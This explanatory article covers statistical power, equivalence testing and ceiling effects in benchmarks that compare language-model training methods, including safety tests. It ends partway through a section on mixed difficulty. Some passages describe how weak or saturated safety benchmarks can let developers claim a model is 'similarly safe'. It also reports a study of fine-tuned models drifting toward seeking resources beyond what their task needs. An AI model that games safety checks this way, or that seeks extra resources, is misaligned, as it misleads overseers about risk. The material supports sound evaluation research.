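# Statistical power of benchmarks to distinguish training methods, and ceiling effects in safety tests

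## What it means for a test to tell two training methods apart

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, that researchers use to compare AI models. Developers of language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, also use benchmarks to choose between training methods, the procedures that produce or change a model. They train one model with each method, give both models the same questions and compare the scores. Often the scores are the same or too close to separate, a result known as parity. The scores alone don't show whether the methods are equally good or the benchmark had little chance of showing a difference between them.

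### Scores and training methods

In the simplest benchmarks, each right answer earns one point, each wrong answer earns nothing, and the score is the average. Two examples are MATH, which has 5,000 questions on mathematical reasoning, and HumanEval, which has 164 Python programming problems. Safety benchmarks often measure failures instead, such as the share of harmful requests a model complies with, so a lower score is better and the best possible score is zero.

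Researchers who test a model on 164 programming exercises want to know how well it programs in general, so they treat the exercises as a sample of all the exercises they could have set. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explicitly assumes that the questions come at random from a much larger, unseen pool, and that the score estimates how the model would do on the whole pool. This is an idealisation, since people write and select benchmark questions for all sorts of reasons, but without some assumption like it, researchers couldn't infer anything from a score about questions outside the benchmark. Miller also points out that a single score usually has little meaning by itself, since whether 65% on MATH is good depends on what other models get.

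Researchers compare training methods from different stages of a model's development. Every language model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. The later stages are called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to reproduce good answers to a set of requests. Preference optimization uses pairs of answers to the same request, where a person or another model has judged one answer better, and training makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. Its best-known form, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the model directly on the pairs without first training a separate model to predict the judgements. Variants of DPO change the formula that determines how strongly each pair affects the model, and some need only single answers marked good or bad. In reinforcement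 learning with checkable rewards, the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each attempt (for example, by comparing a number with the correct answer or running tests on code), and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Most current models go through several of these stages, so a careful comparison changes one stage and keeps the others fixed.

### A comparison is an experiment

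The true difference between two training methods is the gap in scores that researchers would find if they trained a great many models with each method and asked them every question in the pool. In practice, researchers measure the difference using a few models and a few hundred or a few thousand questions. As long as nothing in the set-up systematically favors one method, any discrepancy between the measured difference and the true difference is noise.

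Noise in test scores has several sources. A different sample of questions would shift the results slightly in one model's favor. Models also choose their words partly at random, so a model can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper that presents a software library for comparing models, two evaluations of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models. Training is also partly random, for example in the order in which a model sees its examples. Developers control this randomness with a number called the random seed, and two models trained by the same method with different seeds will score somewhat differently. Testing a single finished model repeatedly doesn't measure this run-to-run variation.

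The size of a measured gap is therefore a poor guide to whether the gap is real. Miller illustrates this with two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon leads by 2.5 percentage points on MATH and trails by 3.1 points on HumanEval. The smaller gap is stronger evidence of a real difference because MATH has 5,000 questions. HumanEval has 164, so its result is compatible with anything from Galleon trailing by 7.2 points to Galleon leading by 1 point.

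A comparison can go wrong in two ways. A false positive occurs when researchers report a difference between methods that are actually equal. By convention, they set up their statistical test so that this happens at most 5% of the time when the methods are equal. A missed difference occurs when one method is better but the comparison fails to show it. Statistical power is the probability that a comparison detects a difference of a given size when that difference exists. The usual target is 80%.

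Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, explain power with two dialogue systems, A and B, where 65% of all people prefer B. If researchers ask 100 people, they have a better than 80% chance of finding a statistically significant preference for B. If they ask only 25, the chance drops to about 30%, so they would usually fail to detect a preference that exists.

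A benchmark's power depends on the size of the true gap between the methods. The same benchmark may have ample power to detect a gap of ten points and almost none to detect a gap of one. The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true difference that a comparison would detect with a stated probability, usually 80%, and researchers can calculate it before they train anything. When a small sample makes power low, only an unusually large measured gap counts as significant, so significant results from small studies tend to exaggerate the true effect, as Card and colleagues show.

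### Four reasons for the same score

Two pupils of equal ability learn fractions, one by method A and the other by method B. Over a very long series of fraction questions, the pupil taught by A would get 60% right and the pupil taught by B would get 70%. The head teacher doesn't know this and wants to use an exam to find out which method is better.

If the exam had ten fraction questions, luck would matter so much that the pupil taught by B would tie or do worse about four times in ten. With a thousand questions, this would almost never happen.

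Another exam has plenty of questions, but they are all sums like 3 + 4, so both pupils get nearly everything right. An exam in university calculus would fail in the opposite way, because both pupils would be guessing. The last exam is a long, well-graded spelling test. It could separate good spellers from bad ones well, but neither method taught spelling.

If the head teacher sees two equal marks and knows nothing about the exam, four explanations remain open:

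1. The methods are equal, or so nearly equal that the difference doesn't matter.
2. The test is too small, so noise swamps the difference.
3. The test is too easy or too hard, so both scores sit at one end of the scale.
4. The test measures something that the training did not touch.

All of these have equivalents in language model testing. A developer might compare two versions of DPO on 100 questions, compare them on arithmetic that every recent model can do, or train a model on mathematics and then test its knowledge of history. Visible differences shrink near the best possible score, which is called a ceiling effect, and near the worst possible score or random guessing, which is called a floor effect. For a failure rate, the "ceiling" is zero, since zero is the best result. A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score near its ceiling and it can no longer reliably tell them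 apart.

The explanations call for different fixes. Adding questions helps when the test is too small. It helps much less when the questions are too easy, and not at all when the test measures the wrong skill, such as spelling instead of fractions. More than one explanation can apply, since a benchmark may be both short and easy.

In the story, each method taught only one pupil, so even a perfect exam would compare two pupils rather than two methods. If the pupil taught by method B had a bad month, B would look worse than it is. Comparing two finished models has the same problem, because each is the product of a single training run and results vary between runs. A researcher drawing conclusions about the methods has to allow for this variation, ideally by training several models with each.

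All four exams lack what medical researchers call assay sensitivity. The FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), guidance on drug trials from the US regulator, defines this as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. The guidance points out that a trial proves it could detect a difference when it finds one treatment better, but not when it finds no difference, because two drugs will also look alike if neither worked under the conditions of the trial. Among the causes of lost sensitivity, it lists patients who tend to recover without treatment, which creates a ceiling effect because a drug has no room to improve on their outcomes.

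The result of a comparison also depends on what is measured. In the FDA's example, a more active clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks might prevent more deaths than an older drug but cause more strokes. It could look better than the older drug if the trial counted only deaths, but worse if the trial counted deaths and disabling strokes together. Benchmark averages can mislead in a similar way, because a training method that improves some answers and worsens others can get the same average score as the method it is compared with.

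### How often people read parity as equality

The mistake is old and common. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, describe a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins in the gullet. The investigators calculated that they needed 1,800 patients, but they enrolled 100, found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective. Their data were compatible with a gap in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points. Altman and Bland put the trial's power to detect a worthwhile difference at 5%, which is no better than the rate at which a conventional test reports a difference when none exists.

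In their second example, such misreadings kept doctors from appreciating the value of a treatment for years. Of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks, only five found a statistically significant effect, but the pooled trials showed a 22% reduction in deaths. Most of the individual trials had failed to detect a real difference.

The same habit appears outside medicine. *Reporting and interpreting non-significant results in animal cognition research* found that abstracts presented 63% of 278 non-significant results as claims of no effect. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024), in *Replication of null results*, discuss replication projects that counted a replication as successful when both the original study and the repeat found nothing significant. Researchers can meet that standard almost every time by using small enough samples.

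Researchers need a way to separate an uninformative null result from a real finding of similarity. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, recommend the equivalence test, in which researchers decide in advance on a margin within which a difference would be too small to matter, then test whether the true difference lies inside it. In one of their illustrations, the margin for a comparison of heart rates is three beats per minute either way. An ordinary significance test finds no significant difference between two small groups, or between two large ones. The data from the small groups can't rule out a gap larger than three beats, so that comparison is inconclusive, while the data from the large groups do rule it out.

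### Why this matters for safety

Most research aims to find a difference, but safety work often aims to show that there is none. For example, a company that changes its training method to make a model better at programming may want to show that the new model refuses dangerous requests at least as reliably as the old one. A weak test is more likely than a strong one to find no difference between the two models, which is the result the company hopes for.

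Rules can attach practical consequences to the claim. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025; GPAI stands for general-purpose AI) is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to comply with part of the EU's AI Act. If a model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than an accepted reference model, its developer does not need an independent external evaluation for the risk in question or have to publish a summary of its safety report. One condition is that the new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, "within a negligible margin of error". A higher score on these benchmarks suggests more risk, typically because it reflects a more dangerous capability. If the benchmarks are so hard that both models score near zero, or so easy that both score near 100%, a considerably more capable model could still score about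 the same as the reference model.

The Code has safeguards against this, requiring developers to allow a sufficiently wide safety margin for measurement error and to have no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has materially increased. The glossary mentions statistical power only as one example of how a developer may show that an evaluation is sound. How much protection these safeguards give depends a good deal on which benchmarks a developer picks.

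Existing safety tests often have little power for such comparisons. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a model that gives unsafe answers 1% of the time and a second model that does so half as often. The eight test suites in the analysis would have between a 15% and a 59% chance of detecting that improvement. Some of them can still show that one model's failure rate is below some limit, which is easier, but a good result on them is weaker evidence about which of two models is safer.

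Incentives make matters worse. The FDA's guidance observes that investigators have less incentive to run a careful trial when they want to show no difference than when they want to show one, because most errors hide differences. It adds that noisy measurements make it harder to rule out a difference larger than a fixed margin, which gives investigators who must do so a reason to reduce noise. A developer who merely puts two safety scores side by side lacks that reason. Even a fixed margin gives limited protection against a ceiling effect, which shrinks both the gap between the scores and much of the noise. Two models can therefore pass an equivalence test on easy questions and still behave quite differently on hard ones.

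Under FDA guidance, a trial that tests whether a drug causes a particular side effect should ordinarily include a treatment already known to cause it. This treatment, called a positive control, shows whether the trial could have detected the harm if the drug had caused it. The equivalent for language models would be to give the same safety test to a model known to be less safe. If that model also gets a near-perfect score, the new model's good score is very weak evidence that the new training method did no harm.

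## How to calculate whether a comparison can detect a difference

Researchers can calculate the minimum difference a comparison can detect from the noise in the scores, the false positive rate they will accept (usually 5%) and the power they want (usually 80%). Suppose two models are trained by different methods, and model A gets 85% of 1,319 questions right while model B gets 87%. Whether a test of this size can reliably detect a two-point gap depends partly on more than the scores, such as whether both models answered the same questions.

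### The standard error of a score and of a difference

If a model would get a share $p$ of the whole pool of questions right, its score on one randomly chosen question is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The variance of that score is $p(1-p)$. Averaging over $n$ independent questions divides the variance by $n$, and the square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the true one:

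$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For model A this gives $\sqrt{0.85 \times 0.15 / 1319}$, or 0.98 percentage points. For model B it gives 0.93 points.

Suppose for now that each model answered its own separate set of 1,319 questions. The errors in the two scores are then independent, so their variances add:

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2} = 1.35 \text{ points}$$

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured difference. Here it runs from A leading by 0.6 points to B leading by 4.6. The interval includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant.

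### The minimum detectable difference and the sample size

A measured difference counts as significant when it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. It might seem that a true difference of 1.96 standard errors would be large enough to detect, but noise would push the measured difference below the threshold half the time. To clear it 80% of the time, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, since 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. The minimum detectable difference, written $\delta$, is therefore

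$$\delta = (1.96 + 0.84) \times SE_{A-B} \approx 2.8 \times SE_{A-B}$$

With a standard error of 1.35 points, the smallest true gap that a two-sided test at the 5% level can detect with 80% power is 3.8 points. If the true gap is two points, power is 32%, so the comparison would miss the gap about two times in three.

The same equation gives the number of questions needed to detect a chosen difference. If $V$ is the variance of the difference on a single question, then

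$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, V}{\delta^2}$$

In the example, $V$ is $0.1275 + 0.1131 = 0.2406$, and detecting a two-point gap would take about 4,700 questions for each model. Because $\delta$ is squared, detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many questions.

### Asking both models the same questions

In practice both models usually answer the same questions, and some questions are hard for both. Their scores on individual questions are therefore correlated. If researchers subtract one model's score from the other's on each question and analyze those differences, much of the luck in the choice of questions cancels. This is a paired comparison, and its variance per question is

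$$V = V_A + V_B - 2\rho\sqrt{V_A V_B}$$

where $V_A$ and $V_B$ are the variances of each model's score on a single question and $\rho$ is the correlation between the scores. With a correlation of 0.5, $V$ falls by half to 0.1205. The standard error drops from 1.35 to 0.96 points and the minimum detectable difference from 3.8 to 2.7. The measured gap of two points is now significant, with a confidence interval from 0.1 to 3.9, although the scores themselves haven't changed.

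Pairing helps because, at this correlation, the models both succeed or both fail on 88% of the questions, and those questions contribute nothing to the gap between them. They disagree on about 160 questions, of which B wins 93 and A wins 67. If their answers were unrelated, they would disagree on about 320, and B's lead of 26 would be weaker evidence of a real difference. Even so, the paired comparison has only a 55% chance of detecting a true gap of two points, and reaching 80% would take about 2,400 questions.

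The assumed correlation of 0.5 is realistic. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on most benchmarks, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. With a correlation of 0.5, the two are also nearly equal here (0.96 and 0.98 points).

Miller does a similar calculation, concludes that detecting a three-point gap takes 969 questions, and so advises that new benchmarks have at least 1,000. Miller assumes equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, which should halve the variance, but mistakenly reduces it by only a third. Those assumptions actually require about 730 questions. The advice is still reasonable as a minimum, though the example above shows that smaller gaps need many more.

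### Noise from questions and noise from answers

Wang splits the noise in a score into two parts. Data noise comes from which questions happened to be chosen for the benchmark, and prediction noise comes from randomness in the model's answers. Their variances add up to the total variance.

Researchers can reduce prediction noise by asking each question $K$ times and averaging the results, which divides that part of the variance by $K$. For a paired comparison,

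$$SE_{A-B}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\left(\omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}{K}\right)$$

where $\omega^2$ is the data variance of the difference and $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the two models' prediction variances. Repetition has diminishing returns because it leaves $\omega^2$ alone. In one of Miller's examples, a model's chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Answering everything twice cuts the variance of the model's score by a third, answering four times cuts it by half, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. For two such models with a correlation of 0.5 and 198 questions, going from one answer to ten lowers the minimum detectable difference from 12.9 points to 6.8. (Miller prints 13.2 and 7.5, because of the same slip.)

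Wang's measurements suggest that prediction noise is usually the larger part of the total noise once the comparison is paired, so averaging over several answers per problem helps a good deal. On HumanEval, two typical models that each solve about half the problems must score 11 points apart for the difference to be significant in an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem. Either pairing or averaging alone lowers this threshold to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4. These thresholds apply to the measured gap. The minimum detectable difference at 80% power is about 1.4 times larger, so using both methods lowers it from roughly 16 points to between 3 and 6.

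In another example, Wang compares two training runs that started from the same model, using the 500 software repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified. In a paired analysis with one attempt per task, the gap between the runs was 1.7 standard errors, which is not statistically significant. Averaging each task's results over five successive saved versions of each model increased the gap to 3.5 standard errors.

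Miller advises against lowering a model's sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, though many developers do so to make scores more repeatable. Suppose a model's chance of being right on a set of true-or-false questions is spread evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature zero the model always gives its likelier answer, so it gets every question above one half right and every question below it wrong. This removes the prediction noise but triples the data variance from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for a single answer stays exactly the same, but averaging repeated answers can no longer reduce it. Wang found the same pattern on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Most of the noise was data noise at a low temperature and prediction noise at a high one, and the total was similar.

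Repeating a benchmark and reporting the spread of its scores measures only prediction noise. Suppose two models each give the same answer every time they see a question, and one gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right while the other gets 52. Repeated tests would show no spread, but another 100 questions could easily reverse their ranking.

Averaging also affects what the comparison measures. Wang imagines one model that is right 60% of the time on every true-or-false question and another that is right 61% of the time. With enough repeats, the difference becomes statistically significant. But if each model answered many times and submitted its most common answer, both would get 100%. Whether the one-point difference matters depends on how people will use the models.

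### Questions that come in groups

The formulas so far assume that the questions are independent. Reading-comprehension benchmarks often ask many questions about the same passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. Such questions provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones.

A clustered standard error corrects for related questions by adding a term for every pair of questions in the same group. The extra terms roughly cancel if scores within a group are unrelated, and each group counts as one question if its scores are identical. Miller tested Anthropic models on DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. DROP therefore had about the precision of 1,000 independent questions. The ratio was 1.9 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten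 languages, and 1.1 on RACE-H, a set of English exam questions, so the size of the correction is hard to guess without the data.

### What more questions cannot fix

The calculation so far treats A and B as fixed models. Comparing training methods also requires accounting for variation between training runs, which behaves differently from prediction noise. As Wang explains in an appendix, the random seed for an answer affects one question at a time, so good and bad luck average out over a long test. A training seed affects the whole model, so a run that happens to produce a weak model does worse on many questions at once. Asking more questions measures that weakness more precisely but doesn't average it out.

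For a comparison with $R$ training runs per method and $N$ questions that all the models answer, the variance of the measured difference between the methods is approximately

$$\text{Var} = \frac{\tau^2}{R} + \frac{\omega^2}{N}$$

Here $\tau^2$ is the sum of the two methods' run-to-run variances, and $\omega^2$ now stands for all the question-level variance in the difference. (Some of this noise is specific to one run on one question and would shrink with more runs too. Leaving it all in the second term makes the formula slightly pessimistic.)

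Suppose that models trained by the same method have true scores with a standard deviation of one point. Using the paired variance from the example, the minimum detectable differences in percentage points are:

| Training runs per method | 1,319 questions | 10,000 questions | 1,000,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

With one run per method, going from 1,319 questions to a million barely helps, because adding questions doesn't reduce the run term. Five runs per method on the original 1,319 questions do better than one run on a million. The table is also somewhat optimistic, because it treats the run-to-run variation as known. Researchers with a few runs have to estimate it, and those with one run per method can't estimate it from their own data.

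If the analysis ignores the run term, adding questions can make false positives more common. Suppose the two methods are equal and each has one run. With 1,319 questions, a significance test that allows only for question noise would find a significant difference 27% of the time instead of the intended 5%. With a million questions, it would find one 96% of the time. The two models would differ, but the difference would come from the seeds rather than the methods.

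Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, show that training more models does not by itself fix confidence intervals that account for the choice of test questions but not for the seeds. In their simulations, when run-to-run variation was large, these 95% intervals contained the true difference only about 53% of the time, however many runs there were. Extra runs also can't remove the uncertainty from the choice of questions, because questions that happen to suit one method will suit it in every run.

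The one-point standard deviation is an assumption, and real values vary widely. Knopov and Shvai found that the standard deviation among 25 copies of BERT, an older language model, ranged from 0.2 points on one benchmark to 6.1 on another.

### Comparing methods on many benchmarks

Researchers often compare two methods on a set of benchmarks, or rank many models on one. Each comparison has a 5% risk of a false positive. If researchers compare two equally good methods on 20 independent benchmarks, there is a 64% chance that at least one benchmark will show a significant difference.

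The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, the threshold for each is 0.25%, so a measured gap has to exceed 3.02 standard errors instead of 1.96. The minimum detectable difference in the paired example rises from 2.7 to 3.7 points. The power to detect a true gap of 2.7 points falls from 80% to 41%, and restoring it to 80% would take 90% more questions.

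Holm's method recovers some of that power while giving the same protection. It sorts the results from strongest to weakest and tests the strongest against the full correction, the next against a slightly weaker one, and so on until one fails. *evalci* applies it to the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions. Nine models form 36 pairs. After the correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking were not significant. These three gaps ranged from 0.8 to 1.3 points, and each would have been significant as a single comparison under the unpaired formula above. A paired test might have found some of them significant, but it was not possible because the data included only overall scores.

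Corrections for multiple comparisons need care in safety testing. They guard against false alarms, but a developer checking whether a new training method has caused harm may be more worried about missing a real problem. Applying a strict correction across 20 safety benchmarks makes a result of "no significant difference" more likely on each one.

### How to show that two methods are equivalent

The unpaired comparison at the start of this section found no significant difference between A and B, but its confidence interval included a lead of 4.6 points for B, so it can't support a claim that they are equal. An equivalence test reverses the usual starting assumption. It assumes that the methods differ by at least the chosen margin and checks whether the data contradict this.

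The standard version uses two one-sided tests. One tests whether B could be worse than A by the margin or more, and the other whether B could be better by the margin or more. If researchers can reject both possibilities at the 5% level, they can conclude that the difference lies inside the margin. Checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval fits between minus the margin and plus the margin gives the same answer. The interval is 90% because each side has its own 5% error rate. The two tests need no correction, as *Multiple testing* (2026) explains, because the true difference can't be beyond both ends of the margin at once.

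In the paired example, the 90% interval for the difference runs from 0.4 to 3.6 points. With a margin of four points, A and B pass as equivalent even though the difference is statistically significant, because B is probably better, but by less than four points. They don't pass with a margin of three points, because the interval extends beyond it.

Showing equivalence can take more data than finding a difference. If two models are exactly equal, a test has an 80% chance of showing equivalence only when the margin is at least 2.93 standard errors, or 2.8 points in the paired example. With 1,319 questions, the test could not show equivalence within one point, because the 90% interval extends 1.6 points either side of the measured difference and cannot fit within that margin. An 80% chance at that margin would take about 10,300 questions. These figures apply to two fixed models, and showing that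 the training methods are equivalent also requires enough training runs.

Knopov and Shvai examined an experiment that had too few runs to show whether two ways of training an image model were equivalent. Each method was run twice and scored on how well the model told familiar kinds of images from unfamiliar ones. The average scores were 0.702 and 0.708, and the methods would count as equivalent if their true difference was less than 0.01. The test didn't show equivalence, but in simulations based on the observed variation, it would have done so only about 3% of the time even if the methods were identical. An 80% chance of showing equivalence would have required 12 runs per method if the methods were identical, or about 42 if the true difference was as large as the measured one.

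The figure of 12 is very uncertain because the estimate of run-to-run variation came from so few runs. Knopov and Shvai recommend a pilot with four to six runs per method, followed by a new experiment of the size calculated from the pilot. But when they tested this approach on 1,000 image models that differed only in their seeds, pilots of five runs per method led to experiments that showed equivalence 60% to 66% of the time, below the 80% target. Small pilots underestimate the variation more often than they overestimate it, so it is safer to plan with a high estimate.

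The choice of margin can decide whether two methods count as equivalent. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares ways of routing text through models that use only some of their parts at a time. Five of its ten pairs of designs were equivalent with a margin of 0.02 in prediction error, and all ten were with a margin of 0.03. Researchers who choose the margin after seeing the data can therefore often pick one that gives the conclusion they want. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the smallest margin that its data would support, and sensibly treats it as a limit on how large the difference could be, not as a demonstration of equivalence.

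Drug regulators have a principled way to set a margin. Most of their trials need only one half of the equivalence test, because a new drug is allowed to be better than the standard one. These are called non-inferiority trials. Under the FDA's guidance, the margin can't be larger than the smallest benefit that the standard drug reliably has over a placebo, because with a larger margin a drug with no effect could pass. The margin is usually smaller still, so that a new drug has to keep a good part of that benefit.

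The same reasoning applies to safety training. If safety training reduces a model's compliance with harmful requests from 12% to 2%, a margin of ten points would be far too wide, because a model with no safety training would be exactly at the limit for passing.

### Checking that the test works

A non-inferiority trial can't normally prove its own assay sensitivity, which is its ability to distinguish an effective drug from an ineffective one. Investigators must therefore show that similar trials have reliably separated the standard drug from a placebo, and that nothing about the new trial made it less able to do so. They can't show this for some conditions, such as depression. Antidepressants work, according to the guidance, but well-run trials often fail to distinguish them from placebos. If a new antidepressant matches an old one in such a trial, the result is only weak evidence that the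 new one works.

Past success is an even weaker guide for AI benchmarks, because models change quickly. A safety test that separated good training methods from bad ones two years ago may now be too easy to do so. The more direct solution is a trial that gives one group the new drug, another the standard drug and a third a placebo. If the standard drug beats the placebo, the trial could detect a difference of that size, so the comparison between the two drugs is informative.

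*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) applies similar checks to a safety test. Disposition drift is a change in a model's tendencies, such as its willingness to refuse harmful requests, that further training can cause unintentionally. Kaplan fine-tuned two small models on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of answers that gave subtly harmful advice. The main test measured self-interest, meaning whether a model declines chances to gain resources or access beyond what its task needs. It had 30 questions, each in six wordings, and another model classified the answers. Kaplan treated the six wordings of each question as a cluster.

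Kaplan first ran a null test, in which each model answered everything twice. The true difference between two sets of answers from the same model is zero, so a sound test should find a significant difference only about 5% of the time. It found one in 2 of 40 cases. This result supports the error bars, but it doesn't show that the test can detect a real difference, because a classifier that labeled every answer acceptable would also pass.

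A positive control checks whether a test can detect a difference that is expected to exist. Kaplan compared a version of the model Qwen3.5-9B trained only on harmful advice with one trained only on correct advice. The version trained on harmful advice gave acceptable answers on self-interest 12 points less often, with a 95% confidence interval from 8 to 17 points, so the test could detect a change of about that size. A positive control with a large effect doesn't prove that a test can detect a small one, so Kaplan also calculated the minimum detectable difference, which was about 3 points for this model. For a separate set of 35 harmful requests, it was between 11 and 23 points, so a finding of no change there would be much weaker evidence that the training had no effect.

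With these checks in place, a null result is informative. When three quarters of the training answers were harmful, the model scored only 1.2 points lower on self-interest than the version trained on correct advice. The 90% interval ran from 2.9 points lower to 0.9 points higher, well within a margin of five points. Kaplan acknowledges that the margin was not fixed before the measurements. The interval also doesn't include error from running the two versions on different server set-ups, which could shift scores by up to about 3 points.

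An even larger problem was that all these results came from tests in which Qwen3.5-9B reasoned step by step before answering. When Kaplan switched reasoning off, the version trained on three-quarters harmful advice scored 30 points lower than the version trained on correct advice. The original comparison had passed a null test and a positive control, and its interval was narrow, but its result applied only with reasoning switched on.

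## Why tests that are too easy or too hard hide differences

The calculations so far show how many questions are needed to detect a given gap between two methods, but the size of the gap depends on how hard the questions are. Two methods might differ by twelve points on questions of medium difficulty and by less than half a point on easy ones. Near the ceiling or the floor, noise also shrinks, but more slowly than the gap does, so power falls.

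### The item response model

Designers of school exams have a standard way to describe this, called item response theory. An item is a single question, and the theory models the chance that a given test-taker gets a given item right. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Item Response Theory*, trace its foundations to work in the 1960s. In the widely used two-parameter version, the chance of success is

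$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the test-taker's ability, $b$ is the item's difficulty and $a$ is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates better test-takers from worse ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%.

The formula is simpler in terms of odds. The odds of success are $p/(1-p)$, so a 99% chance means odds of 99 to 1. The natural logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds, is $a(\theta - b)$. If one training method produces more ability than another, its log-odds are higher by the same amount on every item with the same discrimination, easy or hard.

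The percentage score does not rise evenly. A small increase $\Delta$ in log-odds raises $p$ by about $p(1-p)\Delta$, while the noise in a single answer has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,\Delta}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \Delta\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

When scores rise from 50% to 99%, the gap between two training methods becomes about 25 times smaller, but the noise becomes only 5 times smaller. The ratio of gap to noise therefore falls by a factor of 5. The number of questions needed grows with the square of that factor, so the comparison needs about 25 times as many.

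Test designers call $a^2p(1-p)$ the information in an item, where $a$ is the item's discrimination and $p$ is the probability of answering it correctly. Information peaks where difficulty matches ability, and a whole test's information is the sum over its items, as *On the Assessment of Benchmark Suites for Algorithm Comparison* (2021) explains. Because discrimination is squared, doubling it gives an item four times as much information at the same success rate.

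In its basic form, the model reduces everything a language model can do to one number. It also assumes that, once ability and difficulty are fixed, success on one item is independent of success on another.

### One gap at four levels of difficulty

Suppose method B beats method A by 0.5 in log-odds, and the questions within each test are equally difficult. The table uses the unpaired sample-size formula from the previous section.

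| Score of A | Score of B | Gap in points | Power with 254 questions per method | Questions per method for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 1.6% | 0.6 | 10% | about 5,000 |
| 50.0% | 62.2% | 12.2 | 80% | about 254 |
| 90.0% | 93.7% | 3.7 | 33% | about 860 |
| 99.0% | 99.4% | 0.4 | 8% | about 8,200 |

In the last row, A's odds are 99 to 1. Adding 0.5 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by $e^{0.5}$, or 1.65, so B's odds are 163 to 1 and its score is 99.39%. The gap is 0.39 percentage points, and the two variances add up to 0.01595. The formula gives $7.84 \times 0.01595 / 0.00391^2$, or about 8,200.

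The ceiling looks worse than the floor here only because B's advantage moves its score closer to 100% in one case and farther from 0% in the other. A comparison of 98.4% with 99.0% would also need about 5,000 questions. Asking both models the same questions would not reduce the number needed in any of these comparisons, because the questions are equally difficult and pairing has no variation in difficulty to cancel.

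### Narrow error bars on an uninformative test

With 254 questions per method, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about 8.6 points either side in the middle of the range and only about 1.6 points near the ceiling. Someone who judged the two tests by the width of their error bars would pick the easy one, which has a tenth of the other's power. On the easy test, A fails an average of 2.5 questions and B an average of 1.5. (With so few failures the normal approximation behind these figures is rough, but exact methods can't rescue the comparison.)

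The true gap on the log-odds scale is 0.5 on both tests, but the interval extends 0.35 either side on the medium test and 2.0 on the easy one. The wider interval allows for a sevenfold change in the odds of failure in either direction.

Unequal methods can also pass an equivalence test on easy questions because the error bars there are narrow. Suppose researchers set a margin of one percentage point and ask each model 2,700 questions at the 99% level. The test would declare A and B equivalent about 80% of the time, although the same two methods differ by 12 points on medium questions. A one-point margin is loose at this level because it would allow the failure rate to double from 1% to 2%.

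Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, found evidence that low noise alone is a poor guide to whether a benchmark's ranking of small models will match its ranking of larger ones. They compared models trained on 25 different collections of text. For each benchmark, they measured signal as the spread of scores between models and noise as the variation between saved versions of one model late in training. Neither alone predicted well how often the rankings matched, but the ratio of signal to noise did, with a correlation of 0.79. HellaSwag, a test of common sense, was among the benchmarks with low noise and low signal.

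### Averages over mixed difficulty

Real benchmarks contain questions of many difficulties, and the average score can hide a large gap on some of them. Suppose 80% of a benchmark's questions are at the 99% level and 20% are medium questions at the 50% level, and B is again better by 0.5 in log-odds on every question. The overall scores are 89.2% and 92.0%, a gap of 2.8 points, although the gap on the medium questions is 12.2 points. If both models answer the same questions, reaching 80% power requires about 1,150 questions, of which 230 are medium. A test with only medium questions would need 254, so the 920 easy questions add about as much power as 24 more medium questions would.

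The dilution is worse when a method helps only on hard questions. If it raises the success rate by 20 percentage points on the hardest 5% of a benchmark's questions and changes nothing else, the overall score rises by one point.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, describe a benchmark by where its questions lie on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1. If $\Delta(z)$ is the gap between two models on questions of difficulty $z$, the measured gap on $n$ questions is

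$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Delta(z_i)$$

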